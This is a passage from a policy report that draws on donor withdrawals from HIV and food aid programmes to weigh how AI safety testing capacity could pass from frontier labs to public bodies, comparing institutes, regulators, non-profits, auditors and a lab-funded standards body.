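| Syringes in each kit | 60 | 5 |
| Syringes handed out | 55,920 | 10,700 |
| Locations served | 14 | 3 |
| HIV tests | 115 | 55 |
| Total cost | $41,681 | $8,131 |
| Cost per syringe, with the rest of the kit | $0.75 | $0.76 |
| Cost per syringe, without the rest of the kit | $0.28 | $0.53 |

The exchange handed out more than twice as many kits after the exit. A funder who counted only kits ("contacts" in the field) would have concluded that the service was thriving. The cost per syringe also looks stable, but only because staff had removed the bleach and cut back on condoms, swabs and sterile water. Salaries and rent hardly changed, so overheads per syringe rose.

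The 81% figure exaggerates the fall because it comes from comparing a peak month before the exit with an average month after it. The drop is 72% if the peak is instead compared with the exchange's busiest month after the exit, when it gave out 15,850 syringes. The study also covers only one provider, and nobody knows how many different people the kits reached.

Cepeda and colleagues could check this because other researchers in their group were already following 734 people who injected drugs in Tijuana. The estimated chance that one of them had recently received clean syringes from an exchange rose to 51% by September 2013. The odds roughly halved immediately after the Global Fund left, then kept falling.

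Flanagan and colleagues nevertheless describe Mexico's transition as a partial success, and some national evidence supports them. The government had been awarding HIV grants to charities since 2006. It raised that budget from $4.6 million in 2013 to $7.6 million in 2014, and an administrator who had run the Global Fund's prevention work moved to the health ministry and continued it there. But the extra $3 million could not replace the $12 million that the Global Fund had provided in its final year, and the ministry stopped reserving the grants for the groups most affected by HIV. The exchange in Tijuana could therefore shrink even while the national budget grew.

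Nobody can say whether more people in Mexico caught HIV as a result, because the last national survey of the groups at highest risk took place at the end of the Global Fund's project.

### What governments were already paying for

Romania and Tijuana could be unlucky cases. *The Challenges of Transition From Donor-Funded Programs* (Gotsadze, Chikovani and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 HIV and tuberculosis programmes that were expected to lose Global Fund support by 2025, in ten countries from Bulgaria to Uzbekistan. The study drew on interviews with 264 people and scored each part of the programmes for risk.

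The governments already paid for most diagnosis and treatment, apart from some of the more expensive tuberculosis drugs, while donors paid for most prevention. Only Bulgaria and Georgia funded heroin-substitution treatment mainly from their own budgets. All ten countries relied entirely on donors for the surveys that measure HIV and risky behaviour among sex workers, drug users and men who have sex with men.

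Charities did most of the prevention work, and all ten countries had laws that let the state hire them, but only four used those laws in health care. The others often lacked the details needed for a contract, such as a service standard, a pricing method or rules for choosing between bids. Romania's stranded budget was apparently a more extreme version of a common problem.

Countries had imported the Global Fund's drugs under one-time waivers, so the manufacturers had never registered them for normal sale. Once a government had to follow its own purchasing rules, it could be left with local suppliers of doubtful quality. Belarus paid two to eight times the Global Fund's price for some HIV drugs.

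This research, which the Global Fund supported, took place before most of the exits, so it identifies vulnerable programmes but provides little evidence of what later failed. Some of the forecasts have proved correct. EHRA, a network of groups that work with drug users, reports that needle programmes in much of the Western Balkans collapsed after donors withdrew. HIV reporting became irregular in Croatia, which had already left the Global Fund, even though the country hosts a World Health Organization centre for HIV surveillance.

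### The American withdrawal of 2025

The American exit was much larger than all of these. PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, had worked in more than 50 countries since 2003, and about 20 million people depended on the treatment it supported. On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days. The administration then dissolved USAID, the agency that managed about 60% of PEPFAR's money, and cancelled most of its contracts. A waiver let HIV treatment, testing and the prevention of mother-to-child infection continue, but it excluded nearly all other prevention.

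The broadest account of the damage is amfAR's *Measuring the Global Impact of PEPFAR Disruptions*, a survey by an American AIDS research foundation of the organisations that PEPFAR paid directly. Of the 708 organisations contacted, 166 replied, from 46 countries (aidsmap, 2026). Among those that replied, 77% had lost an award or faced a late or doubtful payment. They reported closing 1,714 clinics, drop-in centres and other sites and cutting more than 16,000 local jobs. Almost half of those that lost money found some elsewhere, but only two replaced all of it.

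The survey's percentages need care because only 23% of organisations responded, and nothing can be done to correct for the silence of the other 542. Organisations that had shut down could hardly answer an email, which would make the results understate the losses, but those still receiving American money may have been afraid to answer, which would have the opposite effect. Local organisations were also over-represented, and 63% of them lost an award, compared with 41% of foreign ones. However, reweighting the answers to match PEPFAR's real mix of local and foreign partners lowers the share with a cancelled award by only about two percentage points.

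The figure of 1,714 closed sites, by contrast, is a count from the organisations that replied. It includes no estimate for those that didn't reply or for the smaller groups that organisations hired. If the replies are accurate, the true total is higher.

amfAR's best-known finding, that prevention spending fell by 51%, doesn't depend on the survey at all. It comes from PEPFAR's own accounts for the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Spending on condoms and lubricants fell by 93%, on testing by 22% and on treatment by 15%. Accounts can't show how many people went without a service, but they are free of response bias, and they rank the losses in much the same order as the survey.

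*How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (Colliver, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 103,000 people at 189 clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. In the first five weeks after the funding freeze, 59% fewer new patients enrolled than in the same period of 2024. Tests of viral load, which show whether treatment is working, fell by 33%. Care for existing patients continued, partly because many staff worked without pay. These clinics belong to a research network that has kept records for almost two decades, so they may well have coped better than most. Five weeks is too short to tell whether patients would stay in care once unpaid staff had to find other work.

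The number of people on PEPFAR-supported HIV treatment fell during the year and then largely recovered. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* uses pre-release US government data. After the first quarter, the number on treatment dropped by a total of 3.7 million across 31 countries, including 2.9 million in South Africa. By the last quarter, 48 of the 53 reporting countries were above their starting level or within 5% of it.

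Both the fall and the recovery may be partly artefacts of reporting. A clinic that stops sending reports looks the same in these data as a clinic that stops treating people. In amfAR's survey, 31% of the organisations still open had lost access to data systems they needed, most often because the staff who entered the data had gone. A patient who disappeared from PEPFAR's count may have been getting pills from the national government, especially in South Africa. The Center later added a warning about reporting errors. Still, a lasting collapse in treatment is hard to reconcile with a year-end total of about 20.5 million people, almost the same as in 2024.

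Some groups within that total did worse. The number of children on PEPFAR-supported treatment fell by 14% in a year, aidsmap reports. That number had been falling for years because fewer babies are born with HIV, but in five countries, including South Africa and Kenya, it fell faster than the recent trend.

### Why treatment held

The table shows that the same functions tended to fail in all these places. In the last column, the figures for outreach and monitoring cover only organisations that had lost funding or were waiting for it.

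| Function | Romania | The ten-country study | PEPFAR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | €70 million of state money in 2016 | Mostly government-funded | Spending down 15% |
| Prevention | €0.5 million of state money in 2016 | Mostly donor-funded | Spending down 51% |
| Outreach | Charities running exchanges fell from six to two | Charities, mostly on donor money | 26 of 39 organisations ended outreach to high-risk groups |
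| Monitoring | Injectors tested in public clinics fell from 626 in 2007 to 49 in 2011 | Surveys of high-risk groups wholly donor-funded | 23 of 37 organisations ended monitoring by local communities |

The US government did choose to protect treatment, which is one explanation, but its waiver worked less well than it presumably hoped. Among organisations that had lost money or were waiting for it, 63% of those working to prevent mother-to-child infection had to reduce or stop that work, although the waiver covered it. The figure was 87% for pills that prevent infection, which the waiver mostly excluded. Protected services relied on the same laboratories, deliveries and staff as unprotected ones. Romania had no waiver, yet it also kept its treatment and lost its prevention services.

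Who paid for treatment before the donors left explains the outcome better in Romania and its neighbours, where treatment was already in the national budget, than in East Africa. Donors paid for 75% of Kenya's HIV drugs in 2020, according to Bharali and colleagues, yet clinics there and in neighbouring countries kept their existing patients in care. The clinics may have relied on drugs already in stock for the first weeks.

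The East African records allow a sharper test, because existing and new patients used the same clinics, staff and funder. Existing patients continued to receive care, while enrolment of new patients fell by more than half. This is most likely because existing patients know they need the drugs and come back for them, whereas someone infected last month may not know it until an outreach worker offers a test. When outreach workers lose their jobs, the people they would have tested don't queue or complain, because they don't know they need treatment.

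Politics also affects whether services survive. Eleven organisations in amfAR's survey had lost no money but cut services to comply with new American rules, and seven of them cut services for high-risk groups. Nine of the ten governments in the study by Gotsadze and colleagues criminalise some of the behaviour that puts people in those groups, which makes it harder to spend public money on them. But stigma alone can't decide the outcome, since the Indian government took over Avahan's work with sex workers and drug users and kept it running.

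Treatment may also have held up partly because it fails slowly. The Center for Global Development warns that coverage may fall again as old stocks and stopgap measures run out. PEPFAR found 1.3 million people with HIV in 2025, down from 1.7 million the year before. If the drop means that 400,000 people with HIV were missed, they will need treatment later, and many will be sicker by then.

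## What separated the two, and how far it applies to AI labs

The exits that went well differed from those that collapsed in several ways at once. Avahan had years of preparation and a willing government, and Romania had neither, so comparing the two can't show which mattered more. Twelve American food aid projects offer a somewhat better comparison, because they had the same funder and similar aims and ended at about the same time. Only some of what they had built lasted.

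### Twelve food aid projects

USAID's Food for Peace office funded the projects, and charities such as CARE and World Vision ran them in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya. The charities handed out food, trained volunteer health workers, laid water pipes and taught farmers to grow and sell new crops. Rogers and Coates (2015), in *Sustaining Development*, studied what happened after the charities left. In most places, their team from Tufts University interviewed staff, officials and villagers around the time of the exit and again one and two years later. Two to three years after the exit, the team repeated the household survey that each charity had used to measure its success.

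Results at exit were a poor guide to whether they would last. In Honduras, the Adventist charity ADRA arranged transport and marketing for its farmers until it left. Many of them were selling crops when it left, but the share fell steeply over the next two years. World Vision withdrew gradually, so its farmers had at least a year of managing on their own. A smaller share of them were selling crops at exit, but that share stayed steady. ADRA's project would have looked better on the last day, and USAID judged the charities mainly on their final surveys. In a later summary, Rogers and Coates (2016) concluded that the size of a project's effect at exit was unrelated to whether the effect lasted.

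Projects achieved lasting results only if three things were in place before they ended: a continuing source of money and supplies, the skill to do and manage the work, and a reason for people to carry on. Rogers and Coates call these resources, capacity and motivation. Links to a government department or a commercial buyer often helped, but only if that partner had all three itself.

| Activity | Resources | Capacity | Motivation | After the exit |
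|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piped water, Bolivia and Honduras | Households paid fees | Trained local committees | People wanted water at home | Continued, and in places spread |
| Savings groups, Kenya | Members' own savings | About a year of training | Members gained financially | Continued and multiplied |
| Volunteer health workers, Kenya | No replacement scales or charts | No refresher training | No pay, and falling demand | "Active in name only" |
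| Meals in private schools, India | The government had the money | It already ran school meals | It did not want to feed these schools | The government never took over |

Gradual withdrawal helped too, though it couldn't make up for a missing resource. In Honduras, World Vision and Save the Children had connected their health workers to public clinics well before leaving. The links worked for about a year, but broke down after the government stopped paying for the workers' travel to the clinics.

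### The water tests that stopped

The same water committees that kept the pipes running in Bolivia and Honduras never took up water testing after the charities left. Until then, the charities had tested the water for microbes themselves or arranged for someone else to do it. They told the committees that testing was important and suggested hiring an outside tester or asking the municipality to buy the equipment, but nobody tried out either arrangement before the charities left.

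The committees had enough money and skill to hire a tester. But the water looked clean, and villagers disliked the taste of the chlorine it would have needed after a bad result. The committees had also never had to find a tester themselves.

Rogers and Coates blame both a lack of motivation and a lack of practice. A year of arranging the tests under supervision might have solved the lack of practice, but it would only have postponed the end of testing if the villagers saw no point in it. The villagers' resistance seems to have made the charities give up chlorination while the projects were still running, which suggests that motivation mattered at least as much as practice.

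The savings groups in Kenya learned to run themselves through practice, but their members also wanted the service. CARE trained each group for about a year, then let it run itself and answered questions when something went wrong. Most groups had been independent for some time when CARE left. However, people find saving money rewarding in itself, unlike testing water that looks clear.

### Two American programmes in Uganda

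*The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* (Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues, 2026) compares two donor withdrawals in Uganda. Saving Mothers, Giving Life, a USAID project to reduce deaths in childbirth, ended in the west in 2016. Between 2015 and 2017, PEPFAR stopped supporting ten districts in the north and east where HIV was less common. The researchers interviewed 98 officials, health workers and donor representatives in 2022. Those in the west said the improvements had mostly lasted, while those in two of the eastern districts said HIV care had worsened.

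The maternal project had paid its midwives and nurses on government scales, so local governments could take many of them onto the payroll. PEPFAR had paid for data clerks, counsellors and supply managers, posts that the government's staffing rules didn't include. It also paid some managers several times the government rate. When the money stopped, most of those managers looked for work in districts that PEPFAR still supported.

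The two programmes also gave different amounts of notice. Staff in the west knew from the start that their project would last five years. In the east, PEPFAR held meetings with national officials, but one district official remembered hearing the news and losing the support within three months. Many people didn't believe PEPFAR had gone for good. A health ministry official thought the government had left the gap unfilled because it was counting on PEPFAR to return. PEPFAR returned in October 2020.

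The government absorbed the maternal project, but that may not explain why it survived. The World Bank, Belgium, UNICEF and Save the Children all funded similar work in the area afterwards, and Baylor Uganda, which had run the project, kept importing spare parts for its equipment. The western districts never had to manage without donors. Nobody replaced PEPFAR in the east, where the work also needed more money every year.

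The evidence of decline in the east is also uncertain. Officials pointed to a rise in HIV prevalence from 0.64% in 2015 to 2.2%. The paper dates the second figure to the end of 2020 but attributes it to a survey from 2016–17, so it is unclear how much of any rise came after the exit. Zakumumpa and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for the effects of COVID-19 lockdowns.

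### How weak the causal evidence is

The wider literature has similar problems. Huffstetler, Bandara and colleagues (2022), in *The impacts of donor transitions on health systems in middle-income countries*, screened 11,236 publications and kept 89. They found that smooth exits tended to follow good leadership, early planning and investment in the recipient's own abilities. But 66 of the 89 publications had appeared outside peer-reviewed journals, and many came from the donors themselves. Only six reported health outcomes. Huffstetler and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies because so many left out their methods.

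The review also repeats the claim that, of 37 countries that had graduated from the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for cheap loans to poorer countries, 12 later had to return. The denominator is wrong. The World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) reports that 46 countries had graduated and 13 of them, or 28%, had returned, though three of those have since graduated again. According to the World Bank's *IDA Graduates* page, 37 of the countries that had graduated were outside the fund in July 2020, which may explain the mistake.

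Even the corrected figure is of little help in deciding how to run a handover. Countries returned because they were no longer creditworthy, usually after a recession, a devaluation or a fall in oil prices. Nine of the 13 returned between 1989 and 1994. Nigeria received its last loan before graduation in 1965 and returned in 1989, and no exit plan could have covered a return 24 years later. The returns do show that a recipient can lose its ability to pay long after an exit that seemed sound.

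Shroff, Sparkes and colleagues (2024), in *Managing transitions from external assistance*, looked for common factors in nine donor-funded programmes in China, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Uganda. Four largely kept up their coverage. The researchers list 16 factors associated with success, including clear timelines, economic growth and the use of existing clinics instead of parallel ones. With more factors than programmes, we can't tell which ones mattered. Two of the nine are the Ugandan programmes described above, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

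The Tufts study has a similar problem. The team drew its three factors from the first round of interviews and then tested them on the same 12 projects, none of which had a comparison group. Motivation is especially easy to see in hindsight. If a committee stops testing its water, an interviewer will probably conclude that it didn't care enough. Drought in Kenya and a coup in Honduras also affected the results.

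Donors also choose when to leave, which makes the record of exits look better than it should. According to Brookings' *How do major health donors prepare for country exits?*, Gavi postponed Nigeria's exit from 2021 to 2028, partly because a successful one looked unlikely. An exit that would probably have failed in 2021 is therefore missing from the record.

Kolesar and colleagues built a comparison for the countries that left Gavi, but their method estimates how well a country did and can't identify which preparations helped. Research on aid in general has the same difficulty. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, a review of that research, warns that genuine comparators are hard to find and that many studies rely on hypothetical ones.

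The cases show in some detail how a lack of money, skill or a reason to continue stopped the work. This justifies using the three as a checklist, and a planner should expect trouble if a recipient lacks any of them. There is much less reason to think that supplying all three guarantees success.

### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

A donor normally wants its programme to survive. A frontier lab may be better off if the public testers examining it work slowly or miss things, which makes a handover harder. Help after the donor's exit was almost always good in the aid cases, whether it was Baylor's spare parts or the monthly visits in India. A lab's help is useful too, but the lab can withdraw it when it dislikes the results. AISI's reported exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 shows how easily that could happen, whatever the reason for the exclusion.

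The water committees, in a similar position, avoided ties with municipal governments because they feared the municipalities would take households' fees. They did well without municipal help, except with the testing. Labs are more useful to a public tester than those municipalities were to the committees, and some have cooperated for years, partly because a favourable outside report benefits them. A public body should accept their help, but it shouldn't need that help to reach or publish a finding the lab would dislike, and the lab shouldn't decide when the public body is ready.

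The recipient's motivation may be less of a problem at first, since people who join a testing institute presumably want to test things, but the politicians who fund it may lose interest. Villagers stopped caring about tests because the water looked clean, and a government that has seen no AI disaster may come to feel the same way about testing AI.

The speed of change matters even more. A health ministry that learns to deliver measles vaccine can use that skill for decades. Anthropic alone released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, in less time than the last Avahan programmes spent preparing for transfer. Long preparation still makes sense for contracts, budgets and recruitment, but a set of tests that a lab prepared for handover at the start might be too easy for the latest models by the end.

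The food aid projects give some idea of what to transfer instead. Free inputs left lasting results when people needed them only once, as with water pipes and newly planted forests. But farmers in Kenya whom the projects had trained to teach their neighbours lost much of their audience after the projects left, partly because they had no new information to offer and partly because they had begun to charge. A collection of AI evaluations is more like the farmers' advice than the pipes. The lesson about building skills still applies, but the skill to transfer is making new tests, and the recipient needs a way to keep learning.

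Health programmes also have agreed measures of success. These can mislead, as the count of kits in Tijuana did, but researchers there could at least count the syringes. AI oversight has few such measures. A year without a catastrophe might mean that the testers did their job, that the models were harmless or that everyone was lucky.

Even a good measure can miss a collapse if it isn't checked often enough. In one part of Kenya, 96% of the children surveyed were having their growth checked when the food aid project ended, and 91% were two to three years later. In between, attendance dropped sharply because the free food stopped, and it recovered only when the food returned because of a drought. The lack of agreed measures makes an AI handover harder to judge but doesn't change the basic lesson. Rogers and Coates wanted donors to track signs of independence separately from results, and those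 signs matter more when results are this hard to judge.

Finally, unlike donors, labs don't leave. This makes a handover easier in one respect, since the people who know the models remain available and support need not stop suddenly, as American support did in 2025. But the donor's departure exposed the weak programmes. A public institute could rely on a lab's engineers for years without anyone, even the institute itself, noticing. The Ugandan government apparently did little because it expected PEPFAR to come back, and an institute would be more tempted to do the same if the lab never left. A plan therefore has to include periods in which the lab gives no help beyond the access and information that any outside tester would need.

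Labs also keep hiring, including from the bodies that test their products, and this reverses one of the clearest lessons from aid. In India and Uganda, paying project staff on government scales helped because the state could then afford to keep them. A testing institute that paid its best evaluators on those scales would probably lose them to the companies. The HIV managers in eastern Uganda are a closer parallel, because their high-paying employer was still recruiting in other districts. People also move from labs to public bodies, as AISI's leaders did, but those bodies still have to raise their pay.

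### Conditions for a handover plan

The aid evidence directly supports some of these conditions, but the ones about the lab's role and pay are based mainly on differences between AI and aid.

- For each task, the plan names who will pay for it, who will do it and why they will keep doing it. Planners need to go task by task, because a single water committee could run the pipes well and abandon the tests.
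- The recipient carries out whole evaluations by itself while help is still available. This includes chores that the lab could do faster, such as fixing broken test software. World Vision's farmers had at least a year of this, but for AI it makes more sense to count new models than months.
- The recipient can write new tests and learn new methods without relying on any one lab.
- Someone other than the lab decides what it must hand over and whether the recipient is ready.
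- The recipient has permanent posts for the specialists it needs, at salaries that can compete with the labs' offers.
- Somebody checks how well the recipient works without help, separately from the quality of its first reports, and repeats the check for several years.
- Everyone knows from the start when the lab's extra help will end and what will happen if the recipient then fails. These two promises pull against each other, because a recipient that expects a rescue has less reason to prepare. Gavi's rule for returning countries is a reasonable compromise, since it lets them back in but leaves them paying most of the bill.

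## Choosing which institution should hold the capacity

A plan to transfer AI safety oversight must choose among six plausible recipients: a government testing institute without enforcement powers, a regulator with such powers, a government-sponsored research laboratory, a non-profit evaluator, licensed private auditors, and a standards body funded by the frontier labs. Most of the cases in this section come from the United States because it has a working example or a serious proposal of each.

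The institution should be independent of the labs and of politicians, so that neither can change its findings. It must also be able to compete with the labs for staff. The labs shouldn't be able to withdraw its access to their models, and it needs some power to act on a bad result. None of the six institutions is strong on all five criteria, so the choice depends partly on which weakness would do the least harm.

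### A testing institute or a regulator

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, contains a detailed plan for a testing institute without enforcement powers. Congress would make the Commerce Department's testing centre permanent, fund it, and let it hire faster and pay more than most federal offices can. Once the centre had enough skill and staff, labs would have to submit the most capable models to it before public release. The centre would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The lab would then publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model.

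Compulsory testing would be a real gain, since AISI still tests models only when the labs agree. The plan's weakness is its deadline. If the centre couldn't finish in time because it was short of people or computers, the lab could release the model without penalty. A deadline is reasonable, because an understaffed office without one could block a model for months by doing nothing. But Congress would set the centre's budget, so a government that wanted less testing could fund fewer testers without changing the law. A lab could also use up the available time by answering questions slowly. It would be safer to start counting the time only when the testers have working access and the information they asked for.

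Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likens his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The federal government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June without such an agency, and Axios reports that it also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those decisions were improvised, whereas a regulator could set rules that the labs can read in advance.

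An American regulator would have trouble staying independent of the president. After President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) responded in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The article argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. The president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI regulator for blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a rival's.

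A testing centre inside the Commerce Department has the same weakness. But a distorted report probably does less damage than a distorted ban, because other people can test the model after its release and dispute the report. The ruling doesn't affect regulators outside the US, such as the EU's AI Office.

### A laboratory that the government sponsors

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement with a government agency. Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. The new laboratory would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, test models for security risks and advise on export controls. The existing testing centre would supervise it.

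The main argument for a sponsored laboratory is pay. According to the Federation, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A sponsored laboratory is outside the civil service and can set its own salaries. It can also let its researchers publish, and the Federation points out that many top industry researchers have looked for university jobs at much lower pay to get that freedom.

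Money would probably still be tight, judging by the Federation's figures. Its model for a full-sized laboratory is the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per person, which must cover salaries, computers and offices, so the laboratory would have to rely on the appeal of the work to attract staff. The Federation also describes a small prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. With so few people, the prototype might be able to pay each of them more.

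Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and the labs would release several generations of models in that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes saving time by appointing existing centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, to assess models for the national security agencies. These centres already have secure buildings and staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the labs for money. The earlier proposal ruled out the Software Engineering Institute as a substitute for the new laboratory because the institute's mission is defence. The two proposals are compatible if the existing centres take on only cyber and other military questions.

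The laboratory plan's recommendations would not require frontier labs to hand over unreleased models. The plan would also have the laboratory help American companies sell AI abroad. Its researchers would take no money from OpenAI or Google, but their sponsor would want foreign buyers to trust American models, and a damaging test result could undermine that trust. If Commerce sets up the laboratory, it should leave export promotion to someone else.

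### Non-profit evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from labs for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It works mostly on what models can do by themselves, such as long software tasks and AI research, and much less on areas like biological weapons, where governments hold most of the secret information. Because it is private, it can pay more than the civil service, and no politician can dismiss its director.

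Refusing fees protects METR from the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on labs for access. Gadinis notes that it had a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four labs at once. It had much less time with Mythos 5.1. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that companies normally grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. This gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the labs even if they don't pay it.

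A non-profit such as METR can act only by publishing its findings. This gives it some influence, because a lab that wants a favourable report has to accept the risk of an unfavourable one. But the non-profit has no duty to test any particular model, and its donors are not obliged to keep funding it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a non-profit research institute that has done classified work for decades, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. RAND would find it much easier than METR to work with classified information, but it would be less independent of politicians because it relies heavily on government contracts.

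### Private auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it applies to frontier AI developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. It also says that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and that the state's attorney general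 and emergency management agency receive the audit.

Auditors under this law do a different job from AISI or METR. They check compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor can find that a company failed to run the biological risk tests it promised. But if the company tested as promised and set its danger threshold too high or left it vague, the audit may well find no violation. That could have happened with Mythos 5.2, given how vague Anthropic's higher biology threshold was.

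The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so publication may worry the companies more than the fines.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 set out how the state will approve AI verification organisations and create a register of auditors. The register must exist by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law requires, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but a software industry association objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

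Illinois requires audits, and California is building a system for vetting auditors. The two aren't yet coordinated, and Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's register. A newer California bill, the Assure Act, would go further by placing outside safety auditors in major AI companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

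### A standards body that the labs pay for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI industry would provide most of the money for the new body, because the body would need expensive staff and computers. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

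At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The labs would help write the early tests, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed serious enough. As proposed, the fully developed body would be one of the most powerful of the six candidates.

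Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. But public representatives can also have conflicts of interest, and the balance may shift over time.

Developments since July have been less encouraging than the proposal. The White House drafted an executive order to create such a body, but the draft stalled for lack of support inside the administration. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents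 and certifying auditors, but that nobody has yet said how it would enforce them. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the SEC, the labs' version currently answers to nobody outside the industry, so the labs would be sharing oversight capacity with each other rather than transferring it to a public institution.

### How the six compare

The ratings below are judgements about each design as its backers describe it. Only METR is already doing the job.

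| Recipient | Independence from labs | Independence from politicians | Ability to hire | Right of access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute (OpenAI's blueprint) | Strong | Weak | Fair, with special pay rules | Strong once testing is compulsory | Weak: it recommends |
| Regulator (Amodei's plan) | Strong | Weak in the US | Weak on normal federal pay | Strong | Strong: it can block a release |
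| Sponsored laboratory (National AI Laboratory) | Fair: no lab money, but a role in exports | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak: it advises |
| Non-profit (METR) | Fair: no fees, but labs control access | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak: it publishes |
| Private auditors (Illinois) | Weak: the lab hires the auditor | Strong | Strong | Fair: for the yearly audit | Fair: the state can fine the lab |
| Standards body (Hassabis's proposal) | Weak: the labs fund it | Fair | Strong | Weak at first, strong later | Weak at first, strong later |

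The choice between a testing institute and a regulator is closer than it looks. A regulator has more power, but a new one that couldn't yet test models would depend on the labs to interpret test results, so the transfer would be in name only. A good testing team takes years to build, whereas Parliament or Congress can grant the power to block a release in a single vote, which favours starting with the institute.

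The stronger powers may never be granted. OpenAI would make testing compulsory once the centre is ready, and Hassabis would do so once the tests have been shown to work, but neither sets a date or says who decides when the condition has been met. A law could fix the date in advance and require the government to explain any delay.

Private auditors and the standards body both depend on the labs' money, and it's hard to say which that dependence would weaken more. A lab that dislikes its auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year, which it couldn't do with a single standards body. But if the labs gained influence over the standards body, evaluations of every model would become lenient at once. The problem is easier to fix with auditors, since a state could choose the auditor itself and bill the lab. Auditors would then rate about as well as METR on independence from the labs.

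The government institute and the sponsored laboratory would also be almost equally good at hiring. The laboratory is exempt from federal pay rules, but its likely budget leaves little room for high salaries, and AISI has hired well as part of a government. A government willing to make exceptions to its pay scales may not need a separate laboratory.

### The case for leaving testing with industry

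Some people think oversight should start with the companies rather than with public institutions. Gadinis, who has written a book on how companies govern themselves, argues that firms usually build safety systems before governments do and that the EU's AI Act largely copied what they had built. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. The labs also have the models, the engineers and the money, and they can change a test in an afternoon, while an outside body may need that long to get permission to log in.

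These are good reasons for the labs to keep testing, but weaker reasons to let them make the final judgment. Taylor objects that Hassabis's plan "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured." Taylor's alternative would draw on industry's strengths by having government engineers work alongside the labs' teams, where they could see problems while a model was still in development. The Commerce centre would also publish some of its tests so that anyone could check the results. Embedded engineers might grow too close to the labs, which is one reason to make some tests public.

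Gadinis wants outside auditors and a written standard for them to check against, as in accounting, rather than pure self-regulation. In 1973 the accounting profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. The profession controlled the committee for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. The board separated from the industry in 2001, and its members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

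Gadinis takes this as evidence that bodies other than government agencies can write good standards. That seems right, but an agency forced the reform by refusing to accept the club's work, and the reform took 28 years. The labs' new authority will need someone with similar leverage sooner than that.

Government purchasing rules could give a testing institute's findings some commercial weight, even if the institute could not block releases. Taylor wants agencies to buy AI systems only if they come with evidence from public tests, much as federal testing rules have shaped the market for encryption products since 1995. OpenAI proposes banning unevaluated frontier models from government devices.

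### One body or several

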